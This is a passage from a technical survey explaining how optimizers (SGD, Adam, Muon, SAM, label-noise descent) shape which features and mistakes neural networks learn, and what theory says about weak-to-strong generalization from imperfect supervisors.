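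A model can also lose a correct rule if the training text rarely supports it. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether it matched the pronoun to the name after phrases such as "Sue cried because". After 925 steps, it ranked "she" above "he" in 94% of test cases. By step 3,500, its score was close to zero, although the training text still contained examples of the rule. The model had come to favor "he", which was more common overall. Models of the same size kept the rule when trained on a set of children's stories that supported it far more often.

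Li and Sreedhar didn't vary weight decay, so it may not have caused the loss of the rule. But the result resembles ungrokking, in which a network loses a rule when too few examples support it. In a family of public models, models of every size learned the rule early. The smallest then lost it most completely, while those with 410 million parameters or more kept it. Adding examples of the rule to the web text did not restore it in the small model, even at three times the frequency that had been enough in the children's stories.

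## How SGD, Adam and Muon differ

Weight decay discourages a network from keeping exceptions it has learned. The optimizer affects how early the network learns them, because update rules differ in how much influence they give the strong and weak parts of the gradient. SGD uses the gradient as it is, Adam rescales it separately for each weight, and Muon rescales it for a whole layer at once.

### Three update rules

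The weights of one layer form a table W, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The gradient of the loss is a table G of the same shape. As before, gradient descent subtracts η × G from W.

Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size, the square root of a running average of its squares. Theorists often simplify this rule to sign descent, as *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does in its proofs. In sign descent, both averages cover only the latest step, so the ratio for any nonzero gradient g is g/√(g²), which is +1 or −1. The weight therefore moves by exactly η, however small its gradient is.

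Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. Like spectral weight decay, it works with a sum of simple patterns, but it splits up the gradient instead of the weights:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern links one combination of inputs, v, to one combination of outputs, u, and the different combinations are at right angles to each other. The strengths s are the singular values of G. Muon sets all the nonzero ones to 1:

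new W = W − η × (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

In practice, Muon applies this to a running sum of gradients and approximates the result to save time. Developers have adopted it mainly for its speed, and models trained with it include DeepSeek-V4, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). Most of the theory concerns a simplified Muon without the running sum or the approximation.

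Adam and Muon both strengthen weak parts of the gradient, but not always the same ones. Suppose the gradient G of a two-by-two layer contains one pattern of strength 10 and another of strength 0.1. If each pattern involves a single weight, the rows of G are (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). Sign descent and simplified Muon both turn these rows into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both patterns get a step of the same size.

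Now suppose the strong pattern involves the sum of the two inputs and the weak pattern involves their difference. The rows of G become (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). All four numbers are positive, so sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, which moves the weights along the strong pattern alone. Muon still moves them equally far along both patterns. Adam therefore reliably evens out learning speeds only when the features line up with individual weights.

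### One direction at a time, or all at once

A two-layer linear network multiplies the input by two weight matrices in turn. Like linear regression, it can express only linear functions, but it learns them in a different order. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, gradient descent fits all directions at the same rate in linear regression, but in the two-layer network the rate also depends on how strongly the labels correlate with the input along each direction.

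Let s be that strength for one direction, and let a and b be the two layers' weights along it. The network's prediction depends on the product ab, which should reach s. Under gradient descent, the weights move at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

The rate for each layer contains the other layer's weight, so if both weights start out tiny, neither moves much at first. When a and b are equal, their product σ = ab follows

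dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

While σ is small, it grows in proportion to e^(2st), so a direction with a larger s grows exponentially faster. It can finish growing before a direction with a smaller s has grown noticeably.

Simplified Muon sets the strength of each layer's gradient to 1 until the direction is learned. Both weights therefore grow in proportion to time, so σ = t² until σ reaches s. The strength s determines when learning stops but doesn't affect its speed before then.

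The table compares two directions with strengths 4 and 1. Gradient descent starts from σ = 0.001. The unit of time differs between optimizers, so only the order in which each one learns the two directions is comparable.

| Time | Gradient descent, strong (target 4) | Gradient descent, weak (target 1) | Simplified Muon, strong (target 4) | Simplified Muon, weak (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
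| 1 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

If the intent is the strong direction and the mistake the weak one, gradient descent stopped at time 2 has learned all of the intent and 5% of the mistake. Simplified Muon can't match this at any stopping time, because it has learned all of the mistake by the time it has learned a quarter of the intent. If the mistake is the strong direction, Muon does better. At time 1 it has learned all of the intent and a quarter of the mistake, while gradient descent has learned less than 1% of the intent and 43% of the mistake.

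A rule that covers many examples usually has the advantage under gradient descent, because those examples' gradients add up. Dragutinović and colleagues tested what happens when the optimizer removes that advantage. Their linear network had seven input sources, seven outputs and a shared middle layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but the correct answer for a number was always the same. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs.

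SGD learned a mapping that worked for all 49 combinations. Simplified Muon fitted the training data just as well but failed on the combinations it had not seen, because it had learned each training combination separately. Under SGD, weights that serve many combinations receive the sum of their gradients and grow faster. Simplified Muon sets its update's singular values to 1, which cancels this faster growth.

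A small transformer trained to count around a cycle in steps of different sizes gave a similar result. SGD generalized to a step size missing from the training data, and Muon did not. But neither optimizer generalized when the setup used cross-entropy loss, layer normalization or extra feed-forward layers.

### Digits with a pixel that reveals the label

Dragutinović and colleagues also compared the optimizers on MNIST digits, adding one bright pixel to each training image in a position that depended on the digit. A network could therefore get every training label right by reading the digit or by finding the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs and used four test sets to see which feature it relied on.

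| Test set | Added pixel | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | Matches the digit | The digit |
| Digit only | None | The digit |
| Conflict, scored by digit | Belongs to the next lower digit | The digit |
| Conflict, scored by pixel | Belongs to the next lower digit | The pixel's digit |

With SGD, accuracy on the digit-only images kept up with accuracy on the training-style images until the digit-only score peaked. With Muon, the two scores separated before the digit-only score peaked, so the network was already using the pixel by then. On the conflict images, the SGD-trained network ended up following the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon-trained network did the opposite. Both networks still represented both features in their last hidden layer, but the optimizer had changed how much weight each feature got in the answer.

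The two-layer linear network suggests that this happens because the digit is the strong feature at this brightness and the pixel is the weak one. If so, a brighter pixel should reverse the result, and it did. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak than Muon on the digit-only images, but its peak fell below Muon's as the pixel got brighter. The same reversal appeared on the conflict images when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

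These comparisons use the point in training when each network performed best on images without the pixel or with a conflicting one. Held-out images that all contain the matching pixel would not show when that point occurred.

### Why Adam sometimes relies less on shortcuts

Vasudeva and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that Adam relies less than SGD on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one experiment, a two-layer network learned to tell zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a small red patch in the corner, and all the ones and twos had a green patch. On test images with the colors swapped, the network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and the one trained with Adam was 86% accurate.

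Each image in another dataset showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of an automobile or truck. The photograph always determined the label, while the digit matched the label in 95% of images. Accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of digit and vehicle, called worst-group accuracy, was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. After the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 71% and 85%, so both networks had learned more about vehicles than their original accuracy suggested. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on four standard image and text benchmarks.

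Their theory explains the difference with three clusters of points. One class is a single cluster on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. Gradient descent turns every hidden unit toward the horizontal axis, so the network uses only the horizontal coordinate and draws a straight boundary. Sign descent updates the weights on both coordinates in steps of the same size, and the boundary bends toward the best possible one.

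The results are compatible if the spurious feature was the stronger one in Vasudeva and colleagues' datasets. A colored patch or a simple digit may be easier to learn than the intended feature. If so, SGD learns the shortcut first, and Adam helps by learning the features at more even speeds. A faint pixel is a weaker feature than a digit, so learning the two at more even speeds does harm. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam, too, could do worse than SGD in their pixel experiment. Only that experiment varied the strength of a feature directly, so this explanation is less certain for the benchmarks. Vasudeva and colleagues also note that a preference for simple features isn't always harmful.

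### Memorizing shuffled text

Random mistakes are usually weak features, because each one affects few examples. An optimizer that speeds up learning in weak directions should therefore memorize more of these mistakes. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. They divided 40 million tokens of web text into blocks of 1,024 and shuffled the tokens within about half of them. Shuffling keeps the word frequencies but destroys the grammar and meaning, so a model can reproduce a shuffled block only by memorizing it.

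They trained a language model of about 123 million parameters with each optimizer, choosing the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on clean text. To measure memorization, they gave the model 128 tokens from its training text and checked whether it reproduced the next 1, 8 or 16 tokens exactly.

| | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, next token | 93.4% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| Clean text, next 8 | 60.3% | 49.8% | 44.8% |
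| Clean text, next 16 | 40.8% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Shuffled text, next token | 32.9% | 55.8% | 65.0% |
| Shuffled text, next 8 | 1.3% | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| Shuffled text, next 16 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Final training loss | 2.310 | 1.440 | 1.143 |

All three optimizers learned the clean text well before the shuffled text, but Muon started to memorize the shuffled text much earlier than SGD or Adam and ended with twice SGD's accuracy at predicting its next token. In modular addition, by contrast, Liu and Lu found that models initially learned wrong labels faster than correct ones, even with SGD.

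SGD had the highest final loss, so its low score on shuffled text may be partly because it had made less progress overall. But a model that was merely behind should also do worse on clean text, and SGD scored highest there, so it seems to have fitted a different mix of examples. The clean scores measure how well the models reproduced training text, so they don't show which model would predict new text best.

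Liu and colleagues ran this test because Muon's advantage over AdamW in pretraining did not fully carry over to fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained with Muon had a lower loss on instruction-following, code and math data. When they fine-tuned each model with the optimizer used to pretrain it, the Muon model was clearly better only on instruction following. It was about level with the AdamW model on code and slightly worse on math. They suspect that models trained with Muon memorize small fine-tuning sets before learning the patterns in them.

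In these experiments, models switched to SGD for fine-tuning learned the new tasks reasonably well, but for the same improvement they lost much more of what they had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off.

### Rare facts and rare mistakes

Learning weak directions faster is useful when the rare examples are correct. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SGD, Adam and Muon to train a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people. A few people appeared in the training data very often and most appeared rarely. With all three optimizers, the model soon answered questions about the frequently seen people almost perfectly. On the rarely seen people, it did better with Adam than with SGD, and much better with Muon than with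 Adam.

A simple model of memory explains the ranking. Suppose one table of weights stores many facts, and fact j makes up a share p_j of the training data. The gradient is then a sum over facts:

p_j × (predicted answer − given answer) × pattern linking question j to its answer

Gradient descent learns each fact at a speed proportional to its frequency, p_j. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that after t steps the loss on a fact is roughly proportional to 1/(p_j t), so a fact that is 100 times rarer needs 100 times as many steps. With simplified Muon and a step size of 1, the loss on each fact falls roughly as e^(−t), regardless of frequency.

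Wang and colleagues show that sign descent can be as balanced as Muon or far less balanced, depending on how the network represents the facts. This also explains the result in the two-by-two example. When facts share weights, the sign of each entry mostly reflects the common facts.

Li and colleagues also modeled random mistakes by giving each question a random answer with some fixed probability. Simplified Muon still learned all the facts at about the same speed. But their analysis averages over every label the supervisor might give, so the correct answer to each question is always the most common one and there is no individual wrong label to memorize. The analysis therefore proves that simplified Muon helps with learning rare facts, but it doesn't test how much harm rare mistakes would do.

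In a real training set, a rare fact may appear only once. If the supervisor had labeled that example wrong, the gradient would be much the same, so an optimizer that amplifies rare facts would also amplify rare errors. Weight decay had the same problem with the ten sarcastic reviews, because it would have affected ten mislabeled ones the same way. Muon is therefore a better choice when the rare labels are mostly right than when they are mostly wrong.

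### Sharpness-aware minimization

Some procedures change the gradient specifically to delay memorization. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was originally designed to find solutions where the loss stays low if the weights shift a little. *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) studies a version that treats each example separately. For each example, it moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises that example's loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and takes a step using the average of these gradients.

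On CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, SAM's best test accuracy was 17% higher than SGD's. With SAM, the network fitted more of the correct labels before it began to fit the wrong ones. Accuracy still peaked partway through training and then fell, so SAM still needs early stopping.

In a linear classifier, an example with margin z normally pushes on the weights with strength 1/(1 + e^z). SAM computes this strength after lowering the margin by C, which is ρ times the length of the input vector. If C = 1, an example with a margin of 2 pushes 2.3 times as hard as before, while one with a margin of −2 pushes only 1.08 times as hard. Early in training, the examples with positive margins are mostly correctly labeled, so SAM increases the influence of correctly labeled examples relative to mislabeled ones.

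This changes the point at which correct and wrong labels cancel. In the earlier example of 80 correct and 20 wrong labels, their pushes along the shared direction canceled at 16 each once the network gave the true class a probability of 0.8. With C = 1, the correct labels push with a total strength of 32 and the wrong ones with 18, so the network keeps learning the shared direction.

In deep networks, SAM also gives extra weight to correctly labeled examples. Baek and colleagues found that nearly all of SAM's benefit remained when they removed this reweighting and kept only its effect on how the output responds to each parameter. Most of the benefit disappeared when they kept only the reweighting, which they had expected to explain the benefit in deep networks too.

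In a two-layer linear network, that second effect acts approximately as a penalty on the last layer's weights and the hidden layer's activity. Both penalties keep the network's outputs small, so examples it already fits retain some loss and continue to contribute to the gradient. Adding similar penalties to ordinary SGD improved deep networks substantially, though not as much as SAM did.

In the linear case, SAM gives extra weight to examples the student already fits. If the student has learned a systematic mistake early, the examples with that mistake also have positive margins and get the same extra weight.

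### Flipping labels on purpose

Another way to limit memorization is to add label errors during training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure that flips each yes-or-no label with a small probability p at every step. It draws new flips each time, so a flipped label usually reverts to the original at the next step.

The flips prevent the network from becoming certain about any example. If p is 0.1, the average push on an example reaches zero when the network gives its original label a probability of 0.9. Above that, the occasional flipped labels outweigh the original label on average and bring the probability back down. The training loss therefore never approaches zero.

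Huang and colleagues analyze a two-layer convolutional network on two-patch inputs like those described earlier, but with a class signal that is weak compared with the noise in the other patch. Plain gradient descent memorizes the noise patches, which brings the loss close to zero and leaves little gradient for learning the signal. When a different minority of the labels is flipped at each step, the memorization of each noise patch stays below a fixed level, because it depends on a single example whose label keeps changing. The network continues to learn the signal, because all the examples share it and most of their labels are unflipped at any step.

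They prove that, with high probability, plain gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily low training loss but has a test error of at least 24%. With flipped labels, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error is at most 2e^(−Cd/n²), where d is the size of a patch, n is the number of examples and C is a constant. The test error is therefore close to zero when d is much larger than n². In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, flipping labels also improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise.

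The original labels in this theorem are all correct, and the network memorizes noise in the inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that flipping labels removes a supervisor's mistakes. Flipping might help with random mistakes, since a network also has to use the peculiarities of single examples to memorize those. But a mistake that many examples share, such as the one in the "pleasant" reviews, would add up across examples just as the signal does.

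## Students that learn from a weaker model's errors

A trained model used as a supervisor always gives the same input the same label, so all its mistakes are systematic. A student can still outperform the weaker model that produced its labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and in simple models they can prove when it happens. The optimizer can filter out even a systematic mistake, provided the student learns it more slowly than it learns the intended behavior.

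### Random feature networks

A random feature network has one hidden layer, whose input weights are random and never change. Training adjusts only the output weights w₁ to w_M:

f(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x) + … + w_Mσ(u_M·x)

Here uᵢ is the list of random weights of hidden unit i, uᵢ·x is its dot product with the input, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Training this network amounts to linear regression on M random features, so the spectral filter of early stopping applies exactly.

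*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses random feature networks for both supervisor and student. The supervisor has few units. It trains on unlimited correct labels and reaches the best possible weights, so it makes mistakes only because it is too small. The student has many more units, infinitely many in most of the proofs. Its output weights start at zero, and it trains on unlimited inputs labeled only by the supervisor. Neither model is pretrained, so the student's only advantage is its size. Error below means the mean squared distance from the intent, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

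A student this large can express any function its supervisor can, so if training never stops, it will reproduce the supervisor's outputs exactly, including the mistakes.

A simple example shows what early stopping changes. Each input has 101 independent numbers that average zero. The first has a variance of 1 and is also the intended label. The other 100 each have a variance of 0.001. The supervisor has a single linear unit that adds up all 101 numbers, with a random plus or minus sign on each of the last 100. It cannot isolate the first number and can only scale the whole sum. The best scaling factor is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, which gives a mean squared error of 0.091. Shrinking the first number accounts for 0.008 of this error, and the other 100 numbers, which should have no influence, account for 0.083.

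In a very wide student with linear units, the random mixing averages out, so the student's directions are the input numbers themselves. The eigenvalues are the variances of those numbers.

| Stopping time | Share learned of the first number | Share learned of the other 100 | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 0.1% | 0.181 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0.0083 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 9.5% | 0.0090 |
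| 1,000 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 0.041 |
| No stopping | 100% | 100% | 0.091 |

Stopping training at any time between 10 and 100 leaves the student with about a tenth of its supervisor's error. The mistake is perfectly predictable from the input, but the student takes a thousand times as long to learn it as to learn the intent. As with other systematic mistakes, held-out labels from the supervisor could not be used to tell when to stop.

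The example and the theorems both assume that the intent lies in a strong direction. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, as the supervisor gets more units, nearly all of its remaining error falls in the student's weak directions.

### How much the student can gain

Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the supervisor's error is L, a student with linear units can have an error as low as about L², ignoring logarithmic factors, when there are a few strong directions and many weak ones. For ReLU units, they get about L^1.49. If L is 0.01 and the constants are 1, the student's error could be as low as about 0.0001 with linear units and 0.001 with ReLU units.

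Simulations gave slightly better results than the ReLU theorem guarantees. With 16 to 256 units in the supervisor and 16,384 in the student, the student's error at the best stopping time followed 1.18 × L^1.85, where L is the supervisor's error. For linear units the fit was 1.12 × L^2.03. The proven constants can be much larger than these fitted ones. One version of the linear theorem, in which the supervisor's error stays fixed as the problem grows, bounds the student's error by 100L², which guarantees an improvement only if L is below 0.01.

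These powers are more informative than the performance gap recovered (PGR). The PGR is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the improvement it would make if trained on correct labels. If the student could reach zero error with correct labels, a supervisor error of 0.1 and a student error of 0.01 give a PGR of 90%, while a supervisor error of 0.01 and a student error of 0.0001 give 99%. The PGR rises toward 1 as the supervisor improves, even though the student's error follows the same square law.

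No stopping time can do better than the square, apart from a constant factor. The reason is that both models shrink what they learn. If the intent has a mean square of 1, the predictions of the best-fitting supervisor have a mean square of 1 − L. A student that starts from zero never makes larger predictions, on average, than the labels it trains on. Predictions of size √(1 − L) are at least 1 − √(1 − L) away from an intent of size 1, and the square of that distance is at least L²/4. A sharper version of the argument gives

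student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²/4 ≥ ¾L²

| Supervisor's error | Lowest possible error for the student |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A supervisor that is barely better than useless therefore cannot produce a good student in this setting. The simpler bound, (1 − √(1 − L))², also applies to every student in a chain where each learns from the one before, so a chain that begins with an error of 0.9 cannot get below 0.47.

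The limit holds for any features, including pretrained ones, as long as the student's output weights start from zero. A student that starts from pretrained output weights might outperform the supervisor before it sees any labels, and then there is no limit on how much better it can be. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole pretrained network.

The limit also depends on the supervisor being the best model of its size. If a supervisor instead predicts the whole intent plus mistakes with a mean square of 0.5, all in weak directions, an early-stopped student can remove nearly all of that error. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) find an extreme case where supervisor and student are both trained with a ridge penalty, and the student's error can fall with more data at the best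 possible rate even when the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all.

### Bias, variance and the time to stop

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculate the student's error at every stopping time in the setup of Medvedev and colleagues. They consider many supervisors that differ only in their random units, each with its own student. The squared bias is the error of the average of all these students, and the variance measures how far a single student typically is from that average.

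In the example with 101 numbers, the random signs differ from one supervisor to the next, so the average student ignores the last 100 numbers. During training, the squared bias falls from 1 to 0.008, while the variance rises from 0 to 0.083. At the end, the two add up to the supervisor's error of 0.091. Early stopping helps because the bias falls long before the variance rises.

With ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the student's directions can be grouped by polynomial degree. Degree-1 functions are linear, degree-2 functions involve products of two input numbers, and so on. If the input has d numbers, the time needed to learn a degree-k function grows as d^(k+1), so with d = 100, a degree-4 function takes roughly 10,000 times as long as a degree-2 function. The supervisor needs well over d^k units to learn degree-k functions at all.

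For an intent of a single degree, Oliveira and Paquette find that the student's error at a suitable stopping time is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. This raises the exponent for ReLU units from 1.49 to 2, the highest that the limit allows. Suppose the intent has degree 2 and the supervisor has d⁵ units, which gives it an error of order d⁻³. The student's error then depends on when it stops:

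| Highest degree the student has learned | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d⁻⁶ |
| 4 | d⁻⁵ |
| 6 | d⁻³, like the supervisor's |

These theorems describe formulas that treat the random features as Gaussian variables with the same covariance. Oliveira and Paquette assume Gaussian universality without proof, meaning that the formulas also give the errors of the actual ReLU network. In their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input numbers, the formulas were close to the measured errors. The exponent of 1.49 depends on a similar assumption, but the exponent of 2 for linear units does not.

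An intent made of several parts may have no ideal stopping time. Suppose the degree-2 intent also has a small degree-4 part, with a squared size of order d⁻⁵. A student that stops before learning degree 4 misses that part, so its error is of order d⁻⁵. Training long enough to learn it doesn't reduce the order of the error, because the student also learns the supervisor's degree-4 mistakes, which are of the same order. The best possible error is therefore of order d⁻⁵, or L^(5/3), although the student could reach L² if the intent had only one of these parts.

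If the supervisor is too small to learn one part of the intent, the student's gain nearly disappears. A supervisor with d³ units can learn the degree-2 part but misses nearly all of the degree-4 part. If the degree-4 part has a squared size of order 1/d, missing it adds about as much error as the supervisor's degree-2 mistakes. Early stopping can remove the degree-2 mistakes, but no stopping time recovers the missing part, so the student improves on its supervisor by at most a constant factor.

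### Supervisors with too little regularization

The supervisors in these theorems have unlimited correct labels, but a real supervisor learns from a limited number of labels, some of them wrong, and may overfit them. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study whether a student can correct for this overfitting. Supervisor and student are both linear models trained with a ridge penalty, and the inputs vary equally in every direction, so there are no strong or weak directions to exploit.

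Suppose the intended weights have a squared size of 1, and the supervisor has learned them exactly, plus random errors at right angles to them with a squared size of 0.25, so its error is 0.25. A student that trains on unlimited inputs with a penalty of 0.25 times the sum of the squared weights learns the supervisor's weights multiplied by 1/1.25, or 0.8. Shrinking the intended weights adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the student's error, but shrinking the supervisor's errors reduces their contribution from 0.25 to 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, so the student's total error is 0.20. Any positive penalty below two thirds gives some improvement.

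Moniri and Hassani prove that this works only if the supervisor's own penalty was smaller than its best value, σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance in the supervisor's labels, d the number of input dimensions and n the supervisor's number of examples. In that case, any small enough student penalty works if the student has more examples than dimensions. If it has fewer, its penalty must be neither too small nor too large, and sometimes no value works.

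The student in the example also improves only by being less overconfident. Its predictions are the supervisor's predictions times 0.8, so for yes-or-no labels the two models would agree on every input and be equally accurate.

If pretraining has given the student a direction close to the intended weights, the student can apply a weaker penalty along that direction. Moniri and Hassani show that such a student can outperform even a supervisor with the best ridge penalty, if that direction is close enough to the intended weights.

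Moniri and Hassani also analyze neural networks learning a task with an easy component and a hard one, such as holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and reasoning. The supervisor learns only the easy component. The student already has the hard one from pretraining, and one gradient step on the supervisor's labels adds the easy one without erasing the other. The student then has a component its supervisor never learned, which was not possible for the random feature students. However, the theorem covers only the first layer's weights after a single step and doesn't show that the student's error is lower. They warn that longer training on the supervisor's labels could make the student forget the hard component.

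### When more data makes early stopping necessary

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that learns its own features. The supervisor is a linear convolutional network, and the student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units. Each input has three patches, two that carry signals of the class and one that is random noise.

Some signals are easy and others are hard. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign and indicates the same class either way. A linear model that responds positively to one sign must respond negatively to the other, so the linear supervisor must guess on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student can use different hidden units for the two signs.

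In the simulations, 40% of the inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor was 85.1% accurate, about what one would expect if it guessed on the inputs with only hard signals and was right on the rest. Its labels still contain what the student needs to learn the hard signals, because the supervisor uses the easy signal to correctly label the inputs that have both kinds. As a result, about three quarters of the inputs with a hard signal have the correct label.

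Whether the student needs early stopping depends on how many of these labels it gets. With 75 examples, it fitted every label and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor. With 2,000, it ended up more accurate than the supervisor without early stopping. In both cases it could memorize wrong labels using the noise patches, which are much like the private slots in linear regression. The theory gives the threshold number of examples between the two outcomes, up to a constant factor.

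With 20,000 examples, the student learned the signals before it memorized any noise. Its accuracy on new inputs became nearly perfect while its predictions still differed from many of its training labels, in effect correcting the supervisor's errors. Further training lowered its accuracy, which in the experiments often ended up no higher than the supervisor's.

Oh and colleagues prove the early success but not the later decline. Their explanation for the decline resembles the one for early learning with random mistakes: once the student fits the correct labels, the wrong labels on inputs with only hard signals dominate the gradient, and the student unlearns those signals.

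Another experiment used pairs of MNIST digits, with the digits 4 to 9 dimmed to make them hard signals and each digit surrounded by noise. All students trained for 300 epochs. With 500 training pairs, the average student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. With 1,000 pairs it was 2.4 points more accurate, and with 2,500 it was 0.7 points more accurate. That rise and fall fits the theory, but each setting had only five runs, and the standard deviation of the students' accuracy across runs was 1 to 4 points.

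### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

A developer who doesn't know the correct labels can at least measure how much the student disagrees with its supervisor. In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues linked this disagreement to the student's gain. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version with fewer assumptions about the student:

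student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement + remainder

All the terms are averages over the randomness in training. The remainder is zero if the student's prediction is the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced that student.

Disagreement is a good sign only when the remainder is small. In the example with 101 numbers, the student that stops at time 10 disagrees with its supervisor by a mean square of 0.081, and its error is 0.083 lower than the supervisor's. The student that stops at time 1 disagrees more, by 0.194, but its error is 0.090 higher than the supervisor's because it has not yet learned the intent.

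Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, ask which supervisor a developer should choose if several are available. They consider students whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, such as those trained by ridge regression or by early-stopped gradient descent on fixed features. Write T for what training does to the labels. With early stopping, T is the spectral filter. The student learns T(f* + e), which equals Tf* + Te, so its error is the mean square of

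Te − (f* − Tf*)

The first term is the mistake after training has filtered it, and the second is the part of the intent that the student did not learn. The supervisor's own error is the mean square of the unfiltered mistake, e.

The two terms can cancel. Suppose the intended label is 1 and the student learns to predict half of each label it is given. If the supervisor gives the correct label, the student predicts 0.5, but if the supervisor wrongly gives 2, the student predicts 1, which is correct.

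This cannot happen if the student fits the labels as closely as its features allow. Such a student copies the part of the mistake that its features can express and drops the rest, so

student's error = A + mean square of the expressible part of e

Here A is the error the student would have with correct labels, because its features cannot express all of the intent.

Li and Cai give an example with A = 2 in which two supervisors have errors of 8 and 2, an average of 5. The student can express only the second supervisor's mistakes in one case and only the first's in the other.

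| | Supervisor's error | Student's error, first case | Student's error, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Supervisor 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In the first case, the less accurate supervisor produces the better student because all its mistakes are of a kind that the student cannot learn. Choosing or weighting supervisors by accuracy would favor the one that produces the worse student.

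Li and Cai prove that, if the student's features leave enough room, the same sizes and correlations of supervisor errors are compatible with any student error from A up to A plus the error of the combined labels. Predicting the student's error therefore also requires knowing how much of the supervisors' mistakes the student can express.

### Two intents behind the same labels

Unlabeled data doesn't settle the matter either. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical to a developer without correct labels. Each input has three numbers, u, z and v, which are independent coin flips with values of +1 or −1. The student's features can express u and z but not v. The supervisors' labels are

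supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

In one situation, the intended label is ½u + v. In the other, it is −½u − v. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are the same in both, but the errors are not:

| | Intent ½u + v | Intent −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
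| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

If the intent is ½u + v, a student trained on supervisor 1's labels does worse than supervisor 1, so the developer should use supervisor 1 directly. If the intent is −½u − v, the student is the better choice. The developer cannot distinguish these cases with any amount of unlabeled data, or by training more students on different mixtures of the labels. The problem is the same as with the two supervisors who both mark reviews containing "pleasant", except that here the developer also has a second opinion on every input.

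With the best weights, the student's error is 2 in both situations. One unit of that error comes from v, which the student cannot express, and the other comes from z, a mistake that both supervisors make and no weighting removes. Weighting the supervisors equally gives an error of 2.25. Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, no method can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both situations.

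A small number of correct labels is enough to choose the weights. The two students differ only in u, so the developer needs to estimate only one number, the average product of the correct label and u, which is ½ in one situation and −½ in the other. With 100 correct labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most 0.0225, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. With m supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 such numbers, however many weights the student has. Deciding whether a student improves on its supervisor requires different information, in this case the average product of the correct label and v.

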